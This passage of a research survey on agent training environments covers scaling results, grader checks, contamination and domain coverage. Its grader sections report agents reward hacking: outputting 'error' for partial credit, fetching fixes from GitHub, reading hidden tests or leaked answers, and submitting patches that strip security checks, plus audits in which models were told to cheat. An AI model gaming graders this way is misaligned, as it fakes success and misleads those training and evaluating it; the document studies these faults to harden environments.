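| EnvScaler | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | BFCL-v3 multi-turn | 28.9 | 41.9 |
| Agent World Model | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Agent World Model | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | BFCL-v3 | 53.8 | 65.9 |
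| Agent World Model | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| general-agent | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B base | Fine-tuning | BFCL-v3 | 18.9 | 52.3 |
| general-agent | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B base | Fine-tuning | MCP-Atlas (subset) | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The largest gains warrant the most caution. AgentScaler's second stage of training specializes the model in particular domains. Fang and colleagues also found that the databases and code they generated for τ-bench's domains closely matched the official ones. Their τ²-bench scores may therefore reflect how well the model learned retail and airline tasks more than how well it handles unfamiliar office work. The Nemotron model had received no instruction training, so part of its gain probably came from learning to format tool calls. Prime Intellect also ran reinforcement learning on a different model, whose average reward rose from 30%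 to about 70%, but only on the training tasks.

With Agent World Model, Qwen3-8B improved on BFCL by 14 to 21 points in the two simpler, single-turn categories but by only 1.1 points on multi-turn tasks. Wang and colleagues measured a slight gain on multi-turn tasks and a large loss on single-turn tasks for EnvScaler.

EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench, where its 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% to Agent World Model's 33.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the task collections behind EnvScaler may overlap with the benchmark. The gap may also arise because EnvScaler's fine-tuning data includes conversations with simulated customers, while Agent World Model has none. Similarity to the test made little difference in Song and colleagues' own experiment, where a model trained on the half of their environments most like BFCL's scored about the same as one trained on the half least like them.

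### How many environments are enough?

The first few dozen to few hundred environments seem to matter most. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on increasing numbers of environments, scores rose fastest between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly after that. Larger sets of environments also supplied more training examples, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning and got a different result with few environments. Training on ten environments made Qwen3-4B much worse than it was before, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. They didn't have enough compute to train on all 1,000.

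*Agent-World* (2026) describes a separate system that builds environments from real-world sources. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, its average score across four domains roughly doubled over the first few hundred environments and then leveled off. A team with several hundred working environments would probably gain more from adding harder tasks or new kinds of work than from adding another thousand similar office environments.

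Many general-agent tasks are already too easy for strong models. GLM-5.1 has an average solve rate of 79% on the hardest tasks, and it solves half of them at least 98% of the time. Prime Intellect plans to generate harder tasks by testing them against a stronger model.

### Calendar Gym and AutomationBench

Other builders start from software and workflows that people already use. Turing's Calendar Gym reproduces the functions of Google Calendar as more than 25 tools, with a separate database for each session. It grades tasks with database queries. For example, to check whether Alice can edit Bob's project calendar, a query counts the matching permissions, and the count should be one.

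The success rates mentioned earlier, about 90% with exact calendar identifiers and 40% with ordinary descriptions, also come from that task. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) gives them for this one scenario, so they don't measure the effect across office work, although the Agentic AI Foundation post presents them as a comparison across tasks. Agents that failed sometimes picked the first calendar that looked right or invented an identifier.

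Calendar Gym's software is open, but it comes with very little training material. Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment* provides a working server and client with one sample scenario, and users supply their own requests, starting records and grading queries. The example reward function in Turing's post gives a point for any successful tool call, so an agent asked to grant Alice access could earn the point just by listing calendars.

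AutomationBench is a benchmark with many more finished tasks, 600 in all, based on business workflows. One version, AutomationBench-AA, has a public part and a private part. The large gain that Prime Intellect and NVIDIA got on the public part, described earlier, came from training on business automation tasks that were separate from the test tasks.

### Are generated offices too simple?

Real offices have old records, conflicting instructions and software that sometimes fails. Agent World Model's databases average 129 records, fewer than many small businesses create in a week, and its tasks leave out logins and requests that the agent should refuse. EnvScaler doesn't simulate slow connections or network faults, and Song and colleagues warn that rules invented by a language model may differ from those of real businesses. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*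 (2026) groups AgentScaler and EnvScaler among systems that add scenarios within a shared type of environment, so a thousand of their simulated offices may differ in subject but still work in much the same way.

Good benchmark scores don't fully answer this objection, because the benchmarks are simplified too. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept τ-bench's databases and rules as simple as they could. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentGym2* that most agent benchmarks rely on ready-made tools and idealized settings. A model could do well on both the training tasks and the benchmarks without learning to cope with a badly documented system.

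Tests with real tool servers are more informative, and they show only small gains. The category scores on MCP-Universe imply 179 tasks, so Agent World Model's improvement from 6.7% to 11.2% means it solved eight more. On MCP-Atlas, the model trained on general-agent data scored 12.1%, while NVIDIA's finished version of the same model, trained on far more data, scored 45.5%. These results show that some of what models learn in generated offices carries over to real tools, but they are far from showing that it is enough for office work.

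Generated tasks can still be demanding, and they can test skills that are useful in a real office, such as checking a record before acting. In one general-agent task, a pregnant customer asks a spa for a massage with soft pressure. The database lists a "Prenatal Massage" with medium pressure and a "Couples Massage" with light pressure. GLM-5.1 usually books the Prenatal Massage, going by its name rather than its listed pressure, and solves the task only 22% of the time.

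Many failures also involve skills that simple environments can teach. Of 500 failed tool calls that Turing analyzed in Calendar Gym, 51% used the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as a missing calendar identifier or a role that doesn't exist, and another 23% used the wrong tool. Generated offices give an agent plenty of practice at avoiding such mistakes, but builders will have to deliberately add the outages, stale records and contradictory requests.

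*The Tool Decathlon* is a more realistic test, with 604 tools across 32 applications, including Google Calendar and Notion. Xiaomi's small demonstration model scored higher on a verified version after training, mostly because of fine-tuning. A team training an agent for a particular workplace should also set aside a few dozen tasks from that workplace, including its actual records and awkward exceptions, and test the agent on them before generating more simulated offices.

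## Checking that an environment rewards the right thing

A grader gives a false positive when it passes work that is wrong or unfinished, which trains an agent to cheat or stop early. It gives a false negative when it fails work that is right, which trains the agent away from good solutions. The environment builders and lab staff whom Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked robustness to reward hacking as their top quality criterion, and one founder said that achieving it takes many iterations.

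Six checks help to find both kinds of error. The first three need no model, so it makes sense to start with them:

1. Grade the task with no edits. It must fail.
2. Apply the reference solution. It must pass.
3. Repeat both checks to find tests whose results change from run to run.
4. Hide the tests, the expected answers and the original fix from the agent.
5. Read attempts that the grader passed, and some that it failed.
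6. Test the trained agent on tasks from outside the environment.

### Checks without a model

Grading a task before any work is done can expose faults in the grading. When Prime Intellect did this with Multi-SWE, a set of repair tasks in seven programming languages, some tasks counted as solved. *Veritas* (2026) reports 23 tasks in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The right outcome in these tasks appears to be leaving the records alone, so an idle agent scores the same as one that correctly refuses a refund. On 33 other tasks, the grader fails an idle agent but accepts at least one almost-correct result.

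Sometimes the code that reads the test results is faulty. *VerifierBench* (2026) excludes 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because that code counted skipped tests as passes.

Other trivial attempts should also score about zero. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments and audited them throughout the run. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score.

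Changing the formula can remove this kind of free credit. Suppose a program must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, and the grader multiplies the program's success rates on the two kinds of input. A program that guesses at random then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Youden's J, one of the formulas that Zarov and colleagues adopted, adds the two rates and subtracts 1. Random guessing then scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, a program that accepts everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a perfect program still scores 1.

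A reference solution can fail for reasons unrelated to the task's design, such as a missing network connection. In the setup used for *Veritas*, the reference solutions failed the tests on 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more. This check is therefore worth repeating on the machines that will run the training.

One run can easily miss an unstable test. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi requires the same results over eight reruns. But tests that fail at random 5% of the time will still pass all eight runs about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Even a rare failure can harm training. If all eight attempts in a group are correct and the tests randomly reject one, the advantage formula gives the rejected attempt −2.65 and the others +0.38.

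Prime Intellect ran the reference solutions in fresh sandboxes, retried failures up to ten times, and ran extra passes to catch unstable tasks. The share of tasks that survived varied enormously:

| Taskset | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 98.8% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 97.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85.2% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47.5% |
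| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 19.6% |

The figure for SWE-rebench V2 partly reflects languages that Prime Intellect left out entirely because of broken containers, so it doesn't show that four in five tasks are individually faulty. Badertdinov and colleagues had got consistent results from all 32,079 tasks, so rebuilding the containers may recover some of the dropped ones.

A high survival rate shows that tasks run, but it is much weaker evidence that the reward is right. Nearly all R2E-Gym tasks survived, yet Zarov and colleagues found R2E-Gym tasks with empty problem statements. Tasks can also be called "validated" after very limited checks. Prime Intellect reports that all 14,600 TMax sandboxes start and set up correctly, but Zarov and colleagues found 982 TMax tasks without the reference programs they needed.

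### Correct solutions that fail

A grader produces a false positive when it accepts an incorrect solution and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Running the grader on the reference solution shows only that it accepts that one correct solution, not whether it accepts others. For a task made from a pull request, the reference solution was likely to pass anyway, because the developer wrote the tests to go with that fix.

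A task in SWE-bench Verified has the same fault as the made-up `split_units` example earlier. The task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, but the task's tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description doesn't mention. The reference solution passes because it contains `get_annotation`.

The example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which also describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 hard tasks mentioned earlier. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 35.5% of the tasks had tests too strict about the implementation, and 18.8% had tests for behavior that the description left out.

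False negatives can teach a model to guess a developer's habits. Suppose four of eight attempts fix the pylint problem, but only one happens to name its function `get_annotation`, the name the tests expect. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38, including the three that also fixed the problem.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar faults in it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests so thin that incomplete work could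 pass.

Finding false negatives requires solutions written independently of the reference. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a routine in which a coding agent attempts each task four times. A second agent reads the task, the tests, the reference and all four attempts. It first writes down what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the grader's. Tasks where the two verdicts differ, in either direction, go to further review.

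Builders may not suspect the grader when a capable model fails. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects found while building one suite of software tasks. Of these, 24 were false negatives and two were false positives. In all but one case, the builders had at first blamed the model. The paper recommends checking the reference answer when several separately written solutions agree with each other but not with it.

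### Keeping the answers out of reach

An agent that can read the tests can write code that works only for those tests, and an agent that can edit them may be able to pass without writing any code. R2E-Gym's original containers leave the tests readable, and Multi-SWE's leave the grading scripts readable. This is a problem only if the agent works inside the same container. Prime Intellect therefore removes these files and restores them only for scoring.

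An environment has to hide the reference answer as well as the tests. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during their training run, and 60 of those repositories had been revealing part of the reference answer, most often in the feedback shown to the agent. SWE-rebench V2 listed the hidden tests by name after a failed submission. SWE-Gym left the original repair in the repository's version history.

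In about a fifth of Xiaomi's public coding tasks (519 of 2,698), the finished code was still on another branch of the repository. This is hard to reconcile with *MiMo-V2.6*, which describes removing later versions of the code and then having a dedicated agent attack the environments until it could no longer find an exploit. The public release may differ from what Xiaomi used internally. Either way, users should repeat the check, even when a publisher describes a thorough one.

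Removing one source of the answer can also lead agents to another. After Zarov and colleagues cleaned the version history in OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Turning off the network prevents this, but some tasks need it to install packages, so Zarov and colleagues instead wrote rules for each sandbox that allow general package downloads and block the task's own project.

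### A missing bird and a broken scorer

Looking at what the agent produced can reveal problems that the scores don't show. In OpenEnv's pelican-drawing task, for example, seven geometric checks supply 35% of the score, according to Hugging Face's *Pelican SVG Environment*. They look for features such as two level wheels of similar size, something joining them and a rider. The other 65% comes from a vision model, which captions the picture without being told the task and then answers questions about details such as the beak. If the vision model is turned off, the geometric checks determine the whole score, and two circles, a bar and a blob get full marks.

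A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to draw roughly that. In two training runs that left the vision model out of the reward, Qwen's average geometry score on fresh samples rose from 0.374 to 0.619 in one run and 0.643 in the other. The vision model's score stayed close to zero, and the trained model did not draw a bird in either run.

Putting the vision model back into the reward didn't help. It gave nearly every drawing a zero, so there were no differences within a group for the model being trained to learn from. It also made up 65% of the reward, which diluted the geometric checks that had been helping the model learn. Training didn't improve the model's score on either measure. Hugging Face recommends measuring how often a judge gives the untrained model more than zero before paying for a run.

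The geometric checks also gave low scores to some correct drawings, for instance when the rider was larger than the wheels. The errors weren't visible in the average scores, but they were obvious once someone looked at the low-scoring pictures.

OpenEnv's other case, the watercolor-painting project, had a sound enough reward but unreliable infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) reports that the false zeros described earlier affected about 1.5% of attempts overall and 5.2% in the worst run. If failures are independent, about 11% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one false zero at the overall rate, and about 35% would at the worst run's rate.

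The failures probably depended on the painting. Rendering took 69 to 96 seconds and the deadline was 90 seconds, so training may have discouraged whatever was slow to render.

Paniego's fix of leaving those attempts out of training is safe only if the agent can't cause the failure. Otherwise, the agent could avoid a bad score by crashing the scorer. If the vision model fails in the pelican environment, the environment flags the attempt but doesn't raise the weight on geometry to compensate, because that would reward the agent for breaking the model.

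### How often public graders accept bad work

In the largest audits, researchers tried to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass terminal tasks without solving them. They did not show the models the graders, and they used a fourth model to separate cheating from honest solutions. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to cheat on software tasks and also examined successful attempts from three public training sets.

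| Audit | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 terminal tasks, under attack | 323 tasks cheatable (16%) |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 terminal tasks, under attack | 409 tasks cheatable (22%) |
| Rajan | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, under attack by Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference |
| Rajan | The same 49 tasks, under attack by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8%, averaged over three runs |
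| Rajan | 873 successful attempts from SWE-smith's training data | 6.9% were wrong fixes |
| Rajan | 485 successful attempts from R2E-Gym's training data | 5.4% were wrong fixes |
| Rajan | 384 successful attempts from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces | 2.3% were wrong fixes |

The first two rows may not be independent evidence. Both papers report exactly 3,632 successful hacks, so the second count may draw on the same attacks as the first. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, Zhong and colleagues count 13 of 89 tasks as cheatable, while Zeng and colleagues count 47. The overall finding is still useful to anyone training on terminal tasks, because 238 of the 323 tasks in the first audit come from SETA, a public training collection.

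The rates for SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on the attacker and on the definition of wrong behavior. Sonnet 5.5 saw part of the reference fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without that part, the rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be a reasonable repair. Rajan found wrong behavior in 21.8% of tasks when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report described.

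The last three rows are more informative for choosing training data because they measure what graders rewarded when agents were trying to do the work. Rajan ran each patch and the reference on inputs written for the comparison, then had a model decide whether any difference was a real error. In the SWE-smith data, one patch made an exception for the exact input in the test, and another removed security checks from a login service. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym samples contained only patches that differed from the reference, and no person checked the model's verdicts. Across three model reviews, the SWE-smith estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

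The evidence is mixed on whether an error rate of around 5% spoils training. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests changed held-out performance by only 0.20 points. Rajan also cites a project that reports gains after strengthening the tests in R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Average scores may also miss some of the harm. Rajan and Zarov et al. both cite work by Anthropic researchers, who found that models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to misbehave in other settings.

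### What separate grading achieves

The most direct fix is to grade in a second sandbox that the agent never enters. That sandbox receives only the agent's output files, so the agent can't alter the tests or the programs that run them. Prime Intellect still had this on its roadmap in July.

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They first separated the grading, then had a weaker model repeatedly attack and repair each grader. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of attempts:

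| | Original | Separate grading | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Cheats without seeing the grader | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Cheats after reading the grader | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

Separation more than halved cheating by an attacker that couldn't see the grader, without harming honest work. It made almost no difference when the attacker could see the grader, so hiding the grading code is still necessary. It helped less against Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose success rate at cheating without seeing the grader fell only from 23.2% to 19.9%.

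A second sandbox doesn't help when the cheat is inside the submitted files. If the whole project folder is copied into it, tests the agent has altered can be copied too. Zarov and colleagues point out that isolation also can't stop an agent from submitting a table of memorized answers instead of a working program. Their remedy for this is to generate new test cases for every attempt.

Repairs need the same checks as the original tasks. Rajan got a clear result for 105 model-written tests, and 65 of them (61.9%) rejected the reference solution, which would have made the task impossible. A repair can accept the reference solution and still be too strict. Zhong and colleagues accepted repairs to KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, if the reference still passed, but one repair blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code. Having a fresh agent solve the repaired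 task honestly makes such mistakes easier to catch.

### Contamination

The last check is to test the trained agent on outside tasks, which works only if the agent hasn't already seen them. Many models have already seen the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI discovered this by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recalled the Django username bug described earlier and its fix.

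GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from Django's release notes. A high score on such tasks is stronger evidence that a model saw the relevant material in training than that it is skilled.

Training tasks can also contaminate a test. If the training set includes a test task, or a different bug in the same part of the same repository, the score may rise without any improvement on unfamiliar code. Comparing scores before and after training doesn't solve this problem, because the exposure happens during training. Removing test tasks from the training set is the minimum, but excluding every repository that appears in the test, as Jimenez and colleagues did, is safer.

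Prime Intellect describes SWE-rebench V2 as naturally decontaminated because it draws on new pull requests, but that protection lasts only until developers train a model on data newer than those pull requests.

A model's memory can distort the training reward. Zarov and colleagues found that agents in an environment built on past cricket matches won 61.8% of their bets, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market, which is consistent with the model remembering some of the results. Hiding files can't prevent a model from using what it remembers. The team slightly altered the records in a similar environment based on historical storms so that the model couldn't recognize the seasons.

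## Measuring which domains are covered

The public environments described so far cover software, terminals, the web, desktop applications and office tools. People often decide that some other domain has none after searching a hub or two and finding nothing. A more reliable method has four steps:

1. Choose a list of domains before looking at any environments. A list drawn from existing environments can't show what they leave out.
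2. Assign each task to one or more domains, and record how many tasks fit none of them.
3. Compare each domain's share of the tasks with a yardstick, such as its share of employment.
4. Search again by hand in every domain that comes out at or near zero.

The third step is to divide each domain's share of tasks by its share of employment. Prime Intellect's July release is about 54% software tasks, 8% terminal tasks and 38% search tasks. Suppose the software and terminal tasks all belong to computing and mathematics, a group of occupations with 7.6% of US employment. The group's share of tasks is then about eight times its share of employment (0.62/0.076).

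The fourth step is to check whether a gap is real or the search missed existing environments. The July release contains no clinical tasks because Prime Intellect collected tasks for only three domains. A search for FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, quickly finds clinical environments, and one recent paper compares ten of them in a table. The names of a domain's own file formats and software are often better search terms than "reinforcement learning environment". Any environment the search finds still has to pass the checks for trainability.

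### A count of 43 benchmarks

The most detailed study of this kind, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), maps 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks onto the US labor market. It takes its domains from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs and the tasks they involve, which covers 1,016 occupations in 23 job families. It also maps the benchmarks onto O\*NET's 41 general work activities, which the paper calls skills.

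They included a benchmark if the agent acts in an interactive environment and at least some tasks resemble real work. To save money, they sampled large benchmarks in batches of five tasks and stopped once new batches added almost no new domains or skills. This left 10,288 tasks. They used GPT-5 to label each one with every domain and skill that applied. It assigned a valid domain to 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill to 95.5%.

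Employment and salary figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A second model labeled each job task in O\*NET as digital or physical, which gave an estimate of how much of each domain's work happens on a computer.

Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks, mostly through programming. Three other highly digital domains barely appear:

| Domain | Digital share of the work | Share of mapped examples | Approximate number |
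|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 270 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% | 60 |

The percentages are shares of 19,179 examples. That is more than the number of sampled tasks, apparently because a task that fits two domains counts twice.

Large benchmarks don't necessarily cover many domains. WebShop, a simulated online store, has 12,251 tasks but covers only two of the 23 job families, or 8.7% of the domains. GDPval, a set of 220 professional assignments, covers 11, or 47.8%. All 43 benchmarks together cover 13, or 56.5%.

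Benchmarks also concentrate on the skills of getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few benchmark tasks involve interacting with other people, although most jobs do.

The paper's main text and appendix describe its human checks differently. According to the main text, two people checked 90 randomly chosen examples, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. According to the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 examples from each benchmark, and the model matched their judgment 92% and 93% of the time. Both versions suggest that roughly nine in ten mappings are sound. Some disagreements have no clear answer. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could belong to media or computing.

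### What the count leaves open

Wang and colleagues counted benchmarks, not training sets, which is the main limitation for anyone looking for training material. A domain with one small benchmark could have thousands of training tasks, and a domain with several benchmarks could have none.

The smallest shares are the least certain. If one mapping in ten is wrong, about 1,900 of the 19,179 examples are in the wrong domain, over 30 times the number assigned to law. The human check can't show whether the law count is accurate, because a random sample of 90 would probably contain at most one law task.

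The shares also depend on which benchmarks are counted. None of the 43 is devoted to medicine, law or finance. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from January 2026 that isn't among them, has 160 tasks in corporate law. Adding all of its tasks would more than triple law's share, from 0.3% to about 1.1%, though law would still be a small category. Wang and colleagues say they will add new benchmarks to their project website, so it may have later figures.

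US employment is only one way to measure coverage. Law employs relatively few people, so a small share of tasks may be proportionate. Weighting jobs by pay, as Wang and colleagues also did, makes management count for more. Neither measure is much use for assessing work that few people do but that could cause great harm, such as offensive cyber operations.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) instead uses an index that scores each O\*NET task by how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for it. The index counts subjective work as feasible if someone can break it into criteria that a grader can check. This could help distinguish work that nobody has turned into an environment from work that would be hard to turn into one. However, the scores are a language model's estimates, and a high score doesn't mean anyone has tried to build an environment for that task.

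### A taxonomy with a broader meaning of "environment"

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the research literature instead of the labor market. It analyzes 2,183 papers and selects more than 200 notable environments for closer study. Its six application areas, none of them specific to law or management, are navigation, robotics, games, language and digital agents, computer systems and operations, and scientific and real-world applications.

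The taxonomy makes some domains look better supplied than they are. Its healthcare examples include Med-PaLM, which is a model, and MedQA, which is a set of exam questions. Its finance examples do include real training environments, such as FinRL and Gym-Anytrading, but these train an agent to trade on price data. They don't teach a language model to read a company's accounts and write a valuation. A finance entry in the taxonomy therefore doesn't mean that an environment exists for financial analysts' work.

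The July release raises a similar problem. Its 59,907 biomedical search questions make up 16% of the total, so sorting by subject would make biomedicine a major category. Sorting by activity would count them as literature searches, which give an agent no practice at ordering a blood test.

### Medicine

Medicine has much more public training material than you would expect from the benchmark counts. Most of it concerns electronic health records, which hold patients' test results, prescriptions and notes. The training counts are in the environments' own papers or in the comparison table in *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

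| Environment | Work | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHR-Complex | Difficult database queries | 48,092 | 3,915 |
| EHR-RobustGym | Queries that may have no answer | 8,956 | 2,016 |
| MedUIGym | Mixed clinical tasks on a simulated hospital screen | 6,367 | 6,013 |
| MedAgentGym | Biomedical data tasks solved with code | About 4,300 | About 4,800 |
| MedAgentBench-v3 | Looking up records and placing orders by fixed rules | 401 | 107 |
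| PhysicianBench | Complete clinical workflows | None | 100 |

These figures shouldn't be added together, because MedUIGym takes its tasks from 17 earlier collections, including EHR-Complex and PhysicianBench, and several environments use the same patient database.

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of questions that differ in one condition, so that the records contain the answer to only one of them. One unanswerable question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above a certain level. The records show a dose at 9:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no dose followed. The agent must find the evidence that the question is unanswerable and return no answer, so refusing every question earns nothing.

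Before training on these questions, Qwen3-14B solved 12.1% of the answerable ones and 5.9% of the unanswerable ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores to 42.4% and 34.7%, and GRPO raised them to 67.9% and 54.8%. However, the 5,486 pairs come from only 51 query programs, which limits their variety. Half of the test pairs use the same query types as the training set.

MedAgentBench shows why a benchmark with an automatic grader may still be unfit for training. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that did nothing passed 41.7% of the benchmark's 600 tasks, because many patients needed no intervention. A model trained on the tasks with GRPO stopped acting within 200 steps and failed every task that required an order. The paper's corrected version, MedAgentBench-v3, has 508 tasks, and an agent that does nothing passes 8.9%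 of them.

Even on the corrected tasks, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 16.6% to 18.2%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 34.1%. Some orders require an exact medical code that the model is very unlikely to produce by chance, but fine-tuning examples can include the code.

MedUIGym is closer to how clinicians work, since the agent reads screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. After fine-tuning and GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B's average score rose from 6.8 to 20.0 on the eight sources used for training and from 13.1 to 22.2 on nine others. GRPO added 6.3 points on the training sources, but over half of that gain came from one source.

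Complete clinical workflows are the main gap. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives every task its own container with a working health-record server, which is a good technical basis for training. But it has only 100 tasks, and the best model that Qiao, Liu and colleagues tested on all of them solved three. A smaller model would probably get no successes to learn from.

Private records are a large part of the reason. EHR-Complex and EHR-RobustGym both rely on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records with the patients' identities removed. Researchers can get it for free after they complete training and sign a data use agreement, so environments built on it are only partly public. The need for expert judgment is the other obstacle. Clinical specialists can write the rules for replacing potassium once and let a program apply them to every attempt, but it's much harder to write rules for choosing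 among several reasonable treatments. It may also take months to learn whether the treatment helped.

The 2026 survey *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* suggests that the lack of rich, interactive training environments limits medical agents more than model size does. That shortage has eased considerably for querying medical records.

### Law

The public supply of environments for legal work is much smaller, and the training material is mostly Chinese. *LegalEvolver* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,448 criminal cases from two existing datasets. The agent searches legal sources with four tools, then predicts the relevant articles of law, the charges and the prison term. A program can score these predictions against the court's decision, and a language model scores the agent's searches. The task is useful for training, but it covers only a narrow part of legal practice.

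*LegalWorld* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates a Chinese civil dispute from the first consultation to the appeal, with models playing the clients, lawyers and judges. It was built from 75,309 disputes, each with a trial judgment and an appeal judgment. A lawyer's early drafts affect what happens at trial, as they would in a real case.

Several things keep it from counting as a large public training set. The paper promises a public release but doesn't provide one. Its main experiments use 100 cases, and it includes training only as an exploratory test. One complete run takes about 500,000 tokens, so eight attempts at each of 1,000 cases would take about 4 billion. The grader is a language model whose scores often differ from human scores. On a ten-point scale, only 64.4% of the paired scores were within one point of each other.

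Reliable graders are scarce in law more generally. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tested models that score legal answers and found that specially trained reward models transferred to legal tasks less reliably than strong general models did. There are few good examples of expert preferences, and each legal system needs annotators who know both its language and its law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating legal rules into formal logic so that a program can check the reasoning. This could give clean rewards where the rules are precise, but it is still a proposal, and someone would have to translate the law first.

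The main public resource for ordinary law-firm work is a benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). It has 480 tasks, with 160 each in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days on each simulated project, producing the emails, spreadsheets and documents that the agent has to work with. The law tasks take an estimated 2.4 hours each. The files, grading criteria and software are all open, so someone could train on the law tasks, but 160 are too few for much training.

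Client files and legal advice are usually confidential, so real cases are hard to publish. Inventing realistic ones takes a lot of work. For example, 256 experts contributed to the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents.

### Finance

Finance has several benchmarks for analysts' work but little public training material. APEX-Agents has 160 investment banking tasks. According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), FrontierFinance has 220 open-ended questions about investment research and 11,543 grading criteria written by experts. The average of about 52 criteria per question suggests how much work it takes to grade a financial report.

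The only training experiment found here had a very small effect. *FinanceHarness* (2026) describes a benchmark called FinanceGym and a separate set of 172 automatically generated training tasks. Training with GRPO on those tasks raised the benchmark score by 0.4 points. Because there were so few tasks and the reward depended entirely on a model's judgment, the result is weak evidence about whether a larger set would help.

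*GDPevo* (2026) has 240 business tasks in 24 groups, each with five tasks for training and five for testing. It isn't a training collection in the usual sense, because the tasks measure whether an agent can learn from earlier work in the same simulated business. Finance and law have four groups each, which gives each domain only 20 training tasks.

Licensed data is a particular problem in finance. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that a July 2026 update to the APEX-Agents software added a connection to a financial data service whose online mode requires a paid key. Anyone can download an environment like this, but they have to pay for the key to run all of it. Barber and Denain mention a copy of a Bloomberg terminal as an example of a finance environment, but most trade in such environments is private. It's also easier to grade whether a valuation uses the right figures than whether an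 investment was wise, because investment decisions take a long time to prove right or wrong and a good one can still lose money.

### Management

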